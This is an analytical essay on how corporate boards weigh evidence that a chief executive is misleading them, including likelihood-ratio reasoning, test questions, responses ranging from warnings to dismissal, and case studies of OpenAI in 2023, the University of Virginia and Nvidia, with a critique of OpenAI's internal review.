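Their results convert easily into likelihood ratios. Under the strictest definition of deception, which required enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the tenth of calls that the model rated most suspicious included 24.7% of the deceptive calls and 9.9% of the truthful ones, a ratio of 2.5. Under the loosest definition, the ratio was 1.5. A flagged call would raise a director's estimate from 10% to somewhere between 14% and 22%. Only 1.6% of the calls met the strictest definition, so about 96% of the flagged ones were false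 alarms. The labels are also doubtful, because the researchers had to assume the executives knew the accounts were wrong.

*The tangled webs we weave* (Hyde, Bachura and colleagues, 2024) used machine learning to score deception on such calls. Strategic Management Society's *Machine learning can help detect CEO lies and thwart corporate fraud* puts the model's accuracy at 85%, against about 65% for earlier methods. Accuracy can mislead here, because a program that called everyone truthful would be 98% accurate on Larcker and Zakolyukina's strictest definition. If the 85% holds for liars and truthful speakers alike, the ratio is 85/15, or 5.7, which would raise a director's estimate from 10% to 39%, a useful increase but well short of proof.

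The newest test is more discouraging. *Do Earnings Calls Help Predict Financial Restatements?* (Efe, Sapra and Ahmed, 2026) matched 109 calls that came before restatements with 218 calls by similar companies. On the same kind of ranking measure, the words scored 63%, while a model that used only public facts about the company, such as its size and losses, scored 65%. Adding the words to that model produced no detectable gain, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. Much of the words' apparent predictive power came from companies tied to shell companies that had listed to buy a business, many of which restated their accounts in 2021 over a single accounting question.

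A large language model scored 67% on transcripts with the names removed, but it could identify the company in 66% of them. Given only the company's name and the date of the call, it scored 65%. So a director who thinks a chief executive sounds evasive may be reacting to what everyone already knows about the company, and should not count that knowledge twice.

### Questions with known answers

Directors can learn more by choosing what to ask than by listening for clues. A good test question is one that a candid chief executive would almost always answer correctly and a misleading one would often get wrong. The simplest kind is a question whose answer the directors already know, about something the chief executive must also know. For example, if internal audit has told a committee about a failed control, a director can ask at the next meeting how the controls are working.

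Suppose a candid chief executive would answer wrongly 5% of the time, through forgetfulness, and a misleading one 50% of the time. The misleading executive is then 10 times as likely as the candid one to give a wrong answer, and about 0.53 times as likely (50/95) to give a correct one. If one witness's word had led directors to put the chance that the executive is misleading at 31%, a wrong answer would raise it to 82% and a correct one would lower it to 19%.

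The value of asking this question depends on the board's threshold. In the earlier example, with costs counted in millions of dollars, the board with the 70% threshold would have kept the chief executive, at an expected cost of $0.92 million. Asking first and acting on the answer lowers that cost to $0.70 million, a saving of about $220,000. The board with the 30% threshold saves about $900,000, because at 31% it was close to undecided and a wrong guess would have been expensive.

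Other tests take a little longer:

- A director learns of a minor problem from another source, says nothing for two weeks, and sees whether the chief executive reports it.
- The board asks for a written list of what might go wrong next quarter, then compares it with management's own risk papers from the same week.
- The board votes for something small that the chief executive dislikes, sets a date, and checks.
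- A director opens a meeting by asking whether the chief executive would now correct anything in the last set of papers.

The last of these gives an honest person who made a mistake an easy way to fix it, which directors should want. It also makes a later discovery more damning.

Before running a test, directors should write down which results would count for the chief executive and which against. If they would treat even a correct answer as cunning, no result could count in the chief executive's favour. They should also ask only about things a board properly needs to know. Directors would learn something from an invented crisis or a forged complaint, but a chief executive who found out would have good reason to stop trusting them, and staff might well agree. Any test also becomes less informative with use, because a chief executive who expects checks will answer carefully whether or not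 he or she is candid elsewhere, though careful answers still serve the board's purposes.

### Mistakes that make a file look stronger

Collecting only the evidence against a chief executive is probably the most common mistake. A busy chief executive might make a thousand factual statements a year to directors and staff. An honest one who gets 2% of them wrong makes twenty errors, enough to fill an alarming file. Someone who collects only errors will fill such a file whether the chief executive is honest or not, so its existence is almost no evidence of dishonesty.

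Directors should count accurate statements as well as errors. They could pick fifty statements at random and check them all. If an honest chief executive gets 2% wrong and a misleading one gets 10% wrong, directors should expect about one error from the honest executive and five from the misleading one. Five errors would be about 68 times as likely from the misleading executive as from the honest one, while a single error would be about 13 times as likely from the honest one. Directors should adjust both ratios towards 1 because real statements are not fully independent, and one bad briefing can cause several errors.

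Hindsight distorts the likelihood ratio that directors assign to a piece of evidence. After a product fails, an email from the year before looks like a clear warning, and directors forget the forty similar emails about products that did well. They need to judge how probable each item was given what people knew at the time. Dating every item helps, as does asking someone who does not know the outcome to read it.

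Boards also confuse bad luck with bad management. A slump that hits every company in an industry is almost no evidence about any one chief executive, so its likelihood ratio should be close to 1. Jenter, in *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation*, used a data set with 875 forced departures from 1993 to 2009 and found that boards were significantly more likely to dismiss chief executives after low returns across the whole industry. Directors who suspect dishonesty in a bad year should ask whether they would have investigated the same conduct in a good year.

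Dislike is harder to correct because it feels like insight. A director who finds the chief executive arrogant will remember the arrogant remarks and overrate how telling each one is. To check for this, each director can privately write down a ratio for every item before anyone speaks, and the group can then discuss the items on which they differ most. If one director's ratios are all far above everyone else's, either that director knows something the others don't or the ratios partly reflect a grudge.

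Liking a chief executive also distorts the ratios. Hyde and colleagues found that stock analysts, especially the most highly rated ones, tended to give better recommendations to chief executives who were probably deceiving them. The effect was weaker for habitual deceivers. Directors spend more time with the chief executive than analysts do, so they have more chances to notice a pattern but also more time to grow fond of the person.

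## Acting on the judgement: warn, restrict, suspend or dismiss

A board can conclude that its chief executive is probably misleading it and still not know whether to warn, restrict, suspend or dismiss them. The milder measures need less evidence than dismissal because directors can reverse them more easily, but the chief executive also learns from them that dismissal may follow.

### Five measures and what each one needs

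| Measure | What the board should be able to show | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written warning with conditions | Specific, dated lapses that the chief executive cannot dispute | The chief executive complies on paper, or starts to remove critics |
| Limits on authority | Misuse of one particular power | Staff and outsiders go on following the chief executive's orders |
| A separate, independent chair | Signs that the chief executive controls what directors hear | The new chair turns out to be an ally |
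| Paid leave during an investigation | A credible, serious allegation, and a reason to protect witnesses or records | Everyone treats the leave as a dismissal, so returning becomes difficult |
| Dismissal | A case that passes the board's threshold, and a reason why milder measures would fail | The organisation refuses to accept it |

A useful warning states what must change, by what date, and what will happen after another lapse. Directors can then act on a later breach without proving what the chief executive intended. OpenAI's directors had an early chance to do this. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports testimony by Shivon Zilis, a director when ChatGPT came out in 2022, that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a launch it had heard nothing about. Zilis has four children with Elon Musk, who was suing Altman, but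 Toner has also said that management did not tell the board beforehand. If the directors had then made a written rule that management must report every release and its safety review, they could have checked whether management followed it when GPT-4 Turbo came up the following year.

Limits on authority suit a chief executive who has misused one power and is otherwise worth keeping. The board might require its own approval for large deals, product releases, or dismissing the general counsel. It has to tell the people affected, because a supplier who doesn't know about a limit can often hold the company to whatever the chief executive signed. Before imposing any limit, directors should read the employment contract, since many contracts let a chief executive treat a cut in authority as grounds to resign with severance pay.

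A board can make someone other than the chief executive its chair without accusing the chief executive of anything, because many companies routinely separate the two jobs. But the choice of chair matters more than the separation. OpenAI had a separate chair in 2023, Greg Brockman. He was poorly placed to lead an inquiry into Altman because he worked under him as the company's president.

Paid leave lets directors postpone the decision until they know more. Market Basket's directors suspended Demoulas in May 2025 and dismissed him that September. How much leave is worth depends on how undecided the board is. In the invented one-witness file, the chance that the chief executive was misleading the board was 31%. Suppose that investigators would reach the right answer nine times in ten. A board that puts the cost of a wrong dismissal at $3 million and of wrongly keeping the chief executive at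 $7 million is close to undecided, so it should pay up to about $1.65 million for the leave and the investigation. A board with those costs reversed would keep the chief executive without an investigation, so it should pay at most about $350,000.

Dismissing a chief executive for cause usually saves the company the severance pay, but the contract defines what counts as cause and may give the chief executive time to put things right. Dismissal without cause is quicker but costs more. Directors can also negotiate a resignation, which spares them from proving anything, but the chief executive will then want a say in the announcement, and staff and investors may never learn the reason.

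A board does not have to try these measures in order. If a chief executive has already misled directors to get rid of one of them, a warning may only give him or her time to try again.

### Preparing a dismissal

The board's lawyers first have to make sure that the vote will stand. In *Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014), the directors of a software company had privately agreed to replace their chief executive, who was also a director, and told him at a regular board meeting. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors need no advance notice of a regular meeting's agenda. Special meetings do need notice, a company's bylaws may demand more, and a court can still set a vote aside if the other directors obtained it by deceit.

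The successor has to be committed as well as willing. An interim chief executive who accepts the job without knowing the reasons for the change cannot explain them to staff, and has little cause to stand by the directors if staff rebel. Before the vote, directors should show the candidate the case, ask whether they would defend it to the whole company, and agree on a minimum period in the job. If the candidate hesitates, the board can still change its plan.

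Senior staff and the main investors are harder to consult, because any of them might warn the chief executive. If each person has a 5% chance of doing so, there is an 81% chance that nobody does when directors tell four people, and a 46% chance when they tell fifteen. Directors can therefore consult only the few people whose departure would do the most damage, and do so late and in person. They can learn something from everyone else without revealing a plan. For example, a director discussing succession in a quiet month can ask the head of research whom the team would follow if the chief executive fell ill.

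Directors also need to be specific in their public statement. If they write only that the chief executive was not candid, people will immediately ask for details. A better statement might be, "Twice this year the chief executive gave us inaccurate information about safety approvals. We asked for a correction in March and did not receive one." Lawyers often advise saying less, to avoid a defamation claim or a dispute over severance. That advice is reasonable when few people object to the departure, but risky when the chief executive is popular.

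### OpenAI, 16 to 21 November 2023

On the afternoon of Thursday 16 November, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever voted on a video call to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman as chair. That evening they asked Murati to serve as interim chief executive, and she agreed. In Hagey's account, they did not tell her why they were dismissing Altman. They also left it to her to tell Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, just before the announcement.

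The next day they told Altman on another video call and published their short statement about his lack of candour, without examples. Brockman, whom they had expected to stay on as president, resigned that evening, as did three senior researchers. The directors refused executives' requests for details. Much of the evidence had come from Murati, but she testified, according to Khaleej Times, that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman to remain chief executive.

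The directors seem to have misjudged how the staff would react. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". Many of them had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The dismissal put that sale in doubt.

Over the weekend the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner answering, in effect, that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. That position is defensible for a charity, because OpenAI's nonprofit existed to benefit humanity, not to keep a company alive. But the executives wanted to know how the directors would save the company, and the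 answer suggested that they might let it fail. The staff later quoted a version of the remark in their letter to the board.

Sutskever also testified that Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, though he did not know which side had made the first approach. He said the directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, who were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly. By his account, he was very unhappy about the idea, the other directors were much more open to it, and Toner was the most supportive. Toner says his account is untrue, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, finds her highly credible. Either way, directors who were considering a merger a day or two after the dismissal probably had no firm plan beyond appointing Murati.

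By Sunday night Murati was openly working for Altman's return. The directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video streaming site Twitch, who became OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday the staff published a letter calling on the directors to resign and threatening to join Altman at Microsoft, which they said had assured them of jobs. About 500 people had signed by the morning. The final count was over 700, according to The Tech Portal's *OpenAI reinstates Sam Altman to the board, appoints new members* (2024), out of a workforce of about 770. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

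The remaining directors still had all their legal powers, and nobody could outvote them. But Microsoft's offer meant that the staff could leave together without losing their work or, probably, much of their pay, so the directors risked controlling a company with almost no staff. Late on Tuesday 21 November they agreed to bring Altman back. In return, Altman accepted an independent investigation, D'Angelo stayed on the board, and neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at first.

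### Was secrecy a good reason for haste?

The directors say in their defence that Altman would have stopped them if he had known. Their majority was so thin that this fear was reasonable, and later events support it. Altman's side overturned the decision in five days when it had no votes on the board, and would presumably have found it easier to prevent the decision while he and Brockman still had two votes.

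The criticism is also well supported. According to The Verge's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI's board after investigation into sudden firing*, the law firm that later investigated faulted the directors for acting without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to reply. Sutskever himself called the process rushed.

The need for secrecy can explain why the directors did not warn Altman before the vote, but they still gave no reasons after he learned of it on Friday's call. They wanted to protect Murati, but three of their complaints rested on what directors had seen or checked themselves: the GPT-4 approvals, the ownership of the Startup Fund, and the alleged remark about McCauley. They could have published those without mentioning her. Altman might have had good answers, but the staff would then have argued about facts.

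Mowshowitz goes further. He thinks the dismissal failed because the directors, Murati and Sutskever refused to explain it, and that it would have worked with clear reasons and better execution. This is plausible but hard to reconcile with Murati's conduct. She knew the evidence better than anyone, and still wanted Altman back because she thought the company was about to collapse. Full disclosure might have changed fewer minds than Mowshowitz supposes, at least once employees' threat to leave had become credible.

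The directors probably weren't short of time either. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He and the independent directors had talked for weeks about whether to dismiss Altman, but apparently very little about what would happen on the Monday after the dismissal.

The four directors probably had two safer options. They could have used their majority to elect two or more independent directors before moving against Altman. He would have noticed, but filling empty seats is ordinary business, and a majority of six to two would have held even if one director had changed sides. They could also have sent him a written warning. According to tportal's *Altman?*, he wrote in 2026 that he was not proud of his tendency to avoid conflict, which had caused OpenAI great harm. This suggests that he might have accepted some of the criticism in 2023, though he wrote it years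 later and under public pressure. A warning would have been the riskier of the two options, especially for Toner if Altman really was trying to remove her.

So the directors had fair grounds for keeping the plan from Altman until the vote, but much weaker grounds for voting without a committed successor, and almost none for saying so little afterwards.

### The University of Virginia, 2012

Teresa Sullivan had been president of the University of Virginia for less than two years when Helen Dragas, who chaired its board, and Mark Kington, the vice-chair, visited her on 8 June 2012. They told her they had the votes to remove her. Dragas had gathered this support by speaking to board members separately, and the full board had never met to discuss Sullivan's record or hear her reply. Sullivan agreed to resign, and the university announced it on 10 June.

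Dragas gave little explanation beyond citing a difference of philosophy about how fast the university should change. Professors passed a vote of no confidence in the board, donors protested, and thousands of people gathered on campus when the board met on 18 June. At that meeting, Sullivan told the board that she believed in gradual change. Early on 19 June the directors appointed a dean, Carl Zeithaml, as interim president, and Kington resigned from the board later that day. Zeithaml stepped back within days. Dragas published a detailed list of the university's problems on 21 June, eleven days after the announcement.

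Then the state governor, who appoints the board, told its members to settle the matter by 26 June or he would ask all of them to resign. On that date the board, including Dragas, voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan, who stayed until 2018.

No one had shown that Sullivan misled or disobeyed the board. The dispute was about strategy. Directors may dismiss a president over strategy, but they then need to win the argument in public, which Virginia's board had not tried to do. The case also makes it harder to explain OpenAI's staff letter by money alone, because Virginia's professors had no shares to sell and rebelled almost as fast.

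### Nvidia, 2026

Nvidia's directors were better prepared than either of these boards, but they also reversed themselves. Jensen Huang co-founded the company, which designs most of the chips used to train AI models, and had run it for 33 years. He owns 3.5% of it and has no extra voting rights, so he could not replace the directors on his own.

Business Standard's *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang* sets out the events day by day. On 29 October 2026 The New York Times reported that US officials had concluded that Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars of Nvidia chips, and US officials were looking into whether some had reached China illegally. On 7 November the Financial Times reported that Alice Huang and Jensen Huang, who are not related, had had a romantic relationship.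 The claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence remains disputed. China called it groundless, the US attorney general said his department had reached no conclusion, and CNN reported that the available intelligence did not establish it.

On the night of 7 November Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, went to Huang's home and asked him whether the reports were true. Huang confirmed them. The next day the board announced an investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted him. It said it had no reason to believe that company secrets or national security had been compromised and that it still had confidence in Huang, according to NDTV Profit's *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Probe Gets An Outside Investigator*. Bloomberg's *Nvidia hires Wachtell Lipton to lead independent probe involving Jensen Huang* (2026) reported that the independent directors then hired Joon Kim, a former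 acting US attorney now at the law firm Wachtell Lipton.

On 11 November The New York Times reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia executive. The board accepted Huang's resignation that day and announced it on the 12th, according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). Colette Kress, the finance chief, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a director since 1993, became the first person to chair the board separately from the chief executive role. In its announcement, Nvidia thanked Huang for his contributions but gave no reason for his departure. Five days later Jones told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate Huang, and the next day he told employees that it had accepted the resignation because of Huang's "lack of candour".

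Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang concerned the board because she had been a top executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer. He testified on 3 December that the relationship lasted from late 2024 to early 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that in 2025 Teter told him Nvidia would no longer sell to Megaspeed, whose staff had not wanted Nvidia's people to examine their systems. So Nvidia was deciding whether to keep supplying Megaspeed during the relationship, and the directors did not know that their chief executive had a personal interest in the decision.

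Pressure on the board grew quickly. Two investors whose firms held about $2.13 billion of Nvidia shares asked it to keep Huang's return possible, and the shares fell nearly 14% on 20 November. CNA's *Inside the 'war room' that lobbied Donald Trump*, a Financial Times report, describes how Huang's allies lobbied the White House. Vice President JD Vance spoke to Huang and worked with the board. The administration wanted assurances that the government did not regard Huang as a security threat and that he did not face criminal charges, which might help the directors reconsider. President Trump spoke to the board himself.

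On Sunday 22 November the directors spent several hours discussing Huang's conduct with him. He told them about affairs beyond the two already in the press, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Pratidin Time's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Reinstated After Disclosing Additional Affairs to Board*. On Monday they reinstated him unanimously, saying that they were satisfied with his candour and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" made them confident he posed no security risk. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Board Vote* (2026) notes that the announcement did not name the officials.

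The board has published no findings about Huang, and the committee's inquiry continues, as IBTimes UK's *'I Made the Deal'* points out. The directors based their confidence about security on what officials told them, and those officials worked for a president who was publicly campaigning for Huang's return. Trump said the attorney general had confirmed that the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, but the Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed.

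The finding about candour is harder to assess. Huang's disclosures that Sunday count in his favour because he told the directors unwelcome things that the press had not reported, but they also show that he had held something back until then. He has apologised to employees for "some very terrible mistakes". Associated Press' *Jensen Huang Faced Bruising Questions Over Affairs, Chip Smuggling* (2026) reports that he told senators under oath that he never gave Alice Huang sensitive information and did not believe she was a spy, and that he conceded he had not told the board about the relationship. It also reports that Nvidia's general counsel gave contradictory testimony the day before, so the directors now have two sworn accounts to compare.

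Governance scholars have criticised the board harshly. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard told Bloomberg that it had failed to explain why it now found Huang credible, and John Coffee of Columbia said that it seemed to be run out of the White House's "hip pocket". The Straits Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* reports both remarks and that the directors had never identified a successor. The directors also kept Kress, their interim chief executive, out of the talks about bringing Huang back.

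Investors plainly thought Huang mattered, since Nvidia gained nearly $1 trillion in value on the day he returned. But the gain also reflected relief that the turmoil was over, and the earlier fall came during a wider slump in AI shares.

The directors decided twice in eleven days whether Huang should run Nvidia, both times when their own investigation had barely begun. Brad Gerstner, one of the investors backing Huang's return, was right to warn them not to act before they had taken the time to "learn what was done". The directors ended up with a separate chair, a new committee on national security and export controls, a compliance chief who will report to a board committee, and a continuing inquiry. They could have announced all of that on 11 November and put Huang on paid leave. The shares might still have fallen, but the directors would not have had to take back a public promise.

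### What to settle before voting

Directors should agree on the reasons in writing, and each should be willing to defend them in public. At OpenAI, one of the four directors who voted for the dismissal was calling for its reversal by the following Monday. A useful question to ask each director in private is "Would you still vote this way if most of the staff threatened to leave?" A director who isn't sure should say so before the vote.

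Directors also need to decide what would make them change their minds. New evidence that the chief executive was honest is a good reason to reinstate him or her. A falling share price is not evidence of honesty or dishonesty, though it may show that the directors underestimated the damage a dismissal would do. They can estimate that damage beforehand, perhaps as the loss of a third of the staff or a fifth of the company's value, and should vote for dismissal only if they would accept it.

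Someone outside the board can usually force it to act. At Virginia it was the governor, at OpenAI it was the staff with Microsoft behind them, and at Nvidia it was the president and the shareholders. The directors should identify these people in advance and decide what to tell them on the first day and who will do it. They should also settle their minimum terms for backing down, such as an independent investigation and control over who fills the empty board seats, because they will have no time to do so under pressure. They should not publicly rule out anything they might later accept.

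A board that cannot agree on these points should probably choose paid leave, or a warning with limits on the chief executive's authority. Neither requires the board to defend a final verdict before reaching one, though during a leave it will need a capable person to run the organisation.

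## Checking the judgement by internal investigation

OpenAI's directors made an independent investigation one of their conditions for reinstating Sam Altman in November 2023. Such a review can test a board's judgement with more time and better access to records than the directors had. But the organisation under review pays for it and decides how much of the result to disclose.

### How a review works

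The board first passes a resolution that sets up a special committee, gives it a question to answer and lets it hire outside lawyers. After telling staff to keep all relevant records, the lawyers copy and search emails, chat messages and board papers. They usually interview junior witnesses first and the executive under review last, so they can question that person about everything they have learned. The lawyers then report to the committee, which decides what to recommend to the full board and what to publish.

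These lawyers have much less power than a court. An employee who refuses to talk to them may lose their job, but a former employee can decline, and nobody gives evidence under oath. At the start of each interview, US lawyers explain that they represent the company and not the witness. Lawyers call this an Upjohn warning, after a 1981 Supreme Court case which held that legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential, can cover what employees tell their company's lawyers. The privilege belongs to the company, so the company can later give the interview notes to a prosecutor even if the witness objects.

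A witness who understands the warning has reason to be careful, especially if the chief executive is still in charge. Market Basket's directors suspended Demoulas while their investigators worked. Altman was back at OpenAI before the investigators started, and Murati, who had supplied most of the file against him, was still one of his executives. A committee investigating a chief executive who is still in charge can promise in writing to protect anyone who cooperates, keep interview notes away from management, and check a year later whether any witness has lost pay or responsibilities.

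The choice of committee members matters at least as much. In 2003 a Delaware judge refused to defer to a committee that wanted to end a lawsuit accusing Larry Ellison and other Oracle directors of trading on inside information. Both committee members were Stanford professors, and several of the defendants had close ties to Stanford, some as donors. The committee's report ran to more than 1,000 pages, but the judge found that the committee had not proved its independence.

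Committees can also ask lawyers a question that is too easy, such as whether the board had the power to dismiss its chief executive. The answer is nearly always yes. It is much harder to establish whether the chief executive misled the board, because that depends on what people said and knew. Even if the lawyers settle the facts, the directors still have to decide for themselves whether the chief executive should stay.

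Investigators may report in writing or orally. Directors who join later can read a written report, and anyone who holds a copy can compare it with what the company has published. An oral report leaves less for an opponent in a lawsuit to demand. A company that publishes part of a lawyer's findings may also lose its legal privilege over the rest. OpenAI had reason to worry about this, because Musk first sued it on 29 February 2024, eight days before it announced the result of its review.

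A committee that decides whether to publish findings only after seeing them can choose to publish only the favourable ones. Directors can avoid suspicion of doing this by committing to publication at the start.

### The committee at OpenAI

OpenAI's special committee, which Bret Taylor and Larry Summers chaired, hired the law firm WilmerHale on 8 December 2023. Ronan Farrow of The New Yorker said in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth* (The Verge, 2026) that Altman had helped install Taylor and Summers, but the two wrote in 2024 that the old board, including Toner and McCauley, had asked them to serve. Both accounts may be true, since the old directors and Altman's side had to agree on the new board.

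Sutskever told OpenAI's lawyer under oath that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, according to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*. His answer is some evidence of their independence because he had voted to dismiss Altman and WilmerHale had interviewed him. But when the lawyer asked about the integrity of the investigation itself, he said he had been "too removed" to judge it.

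The investigation's timing was a bigger problem than the committee members' ties to Altman. He had been back for more than two weeks when the lawyers started work. If the lawyers had found that he lied to the board, the committee would have had to defend keeping him or reopen a crisis that had nearly emptied the company. Even directors with no ties to him therefore had a reason to hope for a mild result.

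### What OpenAI published

OpenAI announced the result on 8 March 2024 with a short summary of the findings. WilmerHale had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews with former directors, their advisers, executives and others. This was a substantial inquiry, but not a vast one. At 50 documents an hour, four lawyers could read 30,000 in about four weeks. OpenAI did not disclose whether the documents included the safety board's approvals, the Startup Fund's ownership papers or Sutskever's disappearing memo. It wrote that "many" employees had cooperated, but did not say whether others had refused or the lawyers had never asked them.

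The lawyers' brief seems to have been fairly wide, though *An OA update*, a forum post written before the announcement, guessed from leaks that the review was probably too narrow from the beginning and would exonerate Altman. By OpenAI's account, WilmerHale evaluated the management and governance issues that people had brought to the old board, plus others it found itself. But OpenAI published no finding on any of those issues, so an outsider still cannot learn from the review whether Altman misreported the GPT-4 approvals, or what he told Sutskever about McCauley.

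WilmerHale found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the old board had led to the dismissal. Gerut (2024) noted in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI did not explain where the loss of trust came from. Trust would have broken down whether Altman had misled the directors or Sutskever and Murati had wrongly persuaded them that he had. The finding is about equally likely in either case, so it should not change anyone's estimate of whether he misled them.

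WilmerHale's most favourable finding for the old directors was that their public statement of 17 November "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". In it, they had said that Altman was not consistently candid with them, so the finding establishes that they gave their real reason, but not that the reason was correct.

WilmerHale also found that the directors had not acted because they doubted that OpenAI's products were safe and secure, thought it was developing them too fast, or worried about its finances or what it had told investors, customers and partners. This finding covers only the directors' reasons for acting, and they could have been unaware of other problems, so it does not rule out wrongdoing by Altman, though Gerut thought it ended speculation that he had done something nefarious. It also leaves out statements to the board, which were what the directors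 had complained about. A false report to them about safety approvals would be a failure of candour even if every product was safe.

Some of the criticism of the old board is well supported. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, without giving Altman a hearing and without warning important stakeholders. It also found that they had expected the dismissal to ease internal management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. Sutskever's testimony agrees that the process was rushed and the consequences unexpected. WilmerHale was in a better position than anyone to judge whether a full inquiry would have confirmed the directors' suspicions, but OpenAI published no answer to that question.

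The lawyers then found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion". This means only that the dismissal was lawful.

### What "did not mandate removal" means

WilmerHale's remaining finding was that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Conduct that does not require dismissal may still justify it, so Gerut was wrong to write that the review had found that the board should not have fired Altman. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) had a sweeping headline, but its first sentence said more carefully that he was cleared of wrongdoing that would have mandated firing him.

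Very little conduct requires a board to dismiss its chief executive. Directors who catch a chief executive in a lie can normally issue a warning instead. WilmerHale could therefore have used the same words about a chief executive who was entirely honest, one who was careless with facts, or one who had misled directors several times without doing much damage.

WilmerHale's conclusion that Altman's conduct did not mandate removal would imply that it found no lies if the firm held that lying to a board does mandate removal, but OpenAI did not publish the standard the firm applied. When OpenAI announced the conclusion, its board expressed "full confidence" in Altman but reported no finding that he had been honest with the old directors. Such a finding would have been the best possible support for that confidence, so its absence suggests that WilmerHale did not make one. This is only weak evidence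 against Altman, because lawyers often avoid ruling on which of two witnesses is telling the truth, particularly when someone has just sued their client.

The "full confidence" was the opinion of the committee and the board, and nothing in the summary attributes it to WilmerHale.

Toner, who had given evidence to the review, did not accept that it had settled the matter. In May 2024 she accused Altman of withholding information, misrepresenting events and "in some cases outright lying to the board" (Fortune, 2024). She and McCauley also made their case in The Economist. The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members* reports that Taylor and Summers rejected the claims, pointed to the investigation and said they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. Their account is reasonable evidence of how he treated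 them, but much weaker evidence of how he treated the previous board in 2023, since a chief executive who has just lost and regained his job over candour has a strong reason to be candid with the next board.

Taylor and Summers also wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman. This claim goes further than the published summary, in which WilmerHale described only what had motivated the old directors.

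### The report that nobody wrote

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that WilmerHale had delivered its findings in oral briefings and never produced a written report. Farrow told The Verge that many legal experts found this extraordinary, and contrasted it with the firm's reviews of Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom, which ran to hundreds of pages. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes The New Yorker as saying that many current and former employees were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed.

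Altman and others disagree about which directors heard the briefings. OpenAI's 2024 announcement mentions several briefings to the special committee but none to the full board. Altman told the magazine he believed every director who joined after his reinstatement had received them. A person with direct knowledge of the matter called this "an absolute, outright lie". Farrow thought the statement was untrue, but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. That is quite possible, because a committee has good reason not to tell the subject of a review whom it has briefed.

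This dispute should be easy to settle. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined the board on the day OpenAI announced the result, and each of them knows whether anyone briefed them later. The committee's minutes should also show whether anyone did. Some directors told the magazine that doubts about the review could create "a need for another investigation".

There is a reasonable case for keeping the findings from the wider board, because Altman rejoined it on the day of the announcement and might have learned from a written report to all the directors what each witness had said. But the committee could have kept a written report for itself and shown it to new independent directors on request.

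Mowshowitz calls the investigation "mostly fake". He reads the article as saying that the committee dropped a promised inquiry into Altman's earlier conduct and looked only for possible crimes. But the committee announced that the old directors had given their reasons accurately and had been entitled to dismiss Altman, which it would hardly have done if it had wanted only to acquit him. Mowshowitz's objection that no report came out is stronger.

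OpenAI later lost the chance to rely on the review in court. Before Musk's case came to trial in 2026, his lawyers asked the judge to exclude the findings, citing a rule against evidence that could unfairly sway a jury, according to PYMNTS. They also objected that the findings were hearsay and that OpenAI had been selective about which privileged material it disclosed. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) allowed OpenAI's witnesses to tell jurors that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge wanted to avoid "a mini-trial on the investigation itself", which jurors would have needed to judge how far to trust it. She did not rule that the review was poor.

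Farrow pointed out that if OpenAI sells shares to the public, shareholders could use section 220 of the Delaware Code to demand the documents behind the review. Since a 2025 amendment, that right has mostly covered formal records, such as minutes and papers given to directors, and oral briefings leave few of these.

### What the board changed

On the day it announced the result, OpenAI adopted new corporate governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and added board committees, including one on mission and strategy. The enlarged board had seven members, including Altman.

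A hotline would have given Murati another way to raise her complaints, though OpenAI did not say in its announcement who receives reports about the chief executive. The conflict policy is relevant to the old board's complaint about the Startup Fund. The directors would not have learned about the launch of ChatGPT or the early test of GPT-4 in India through either measure. OpenAI did not announce a rule requiring management to tell the board about releases in advance, though the new guidelines may contain one.

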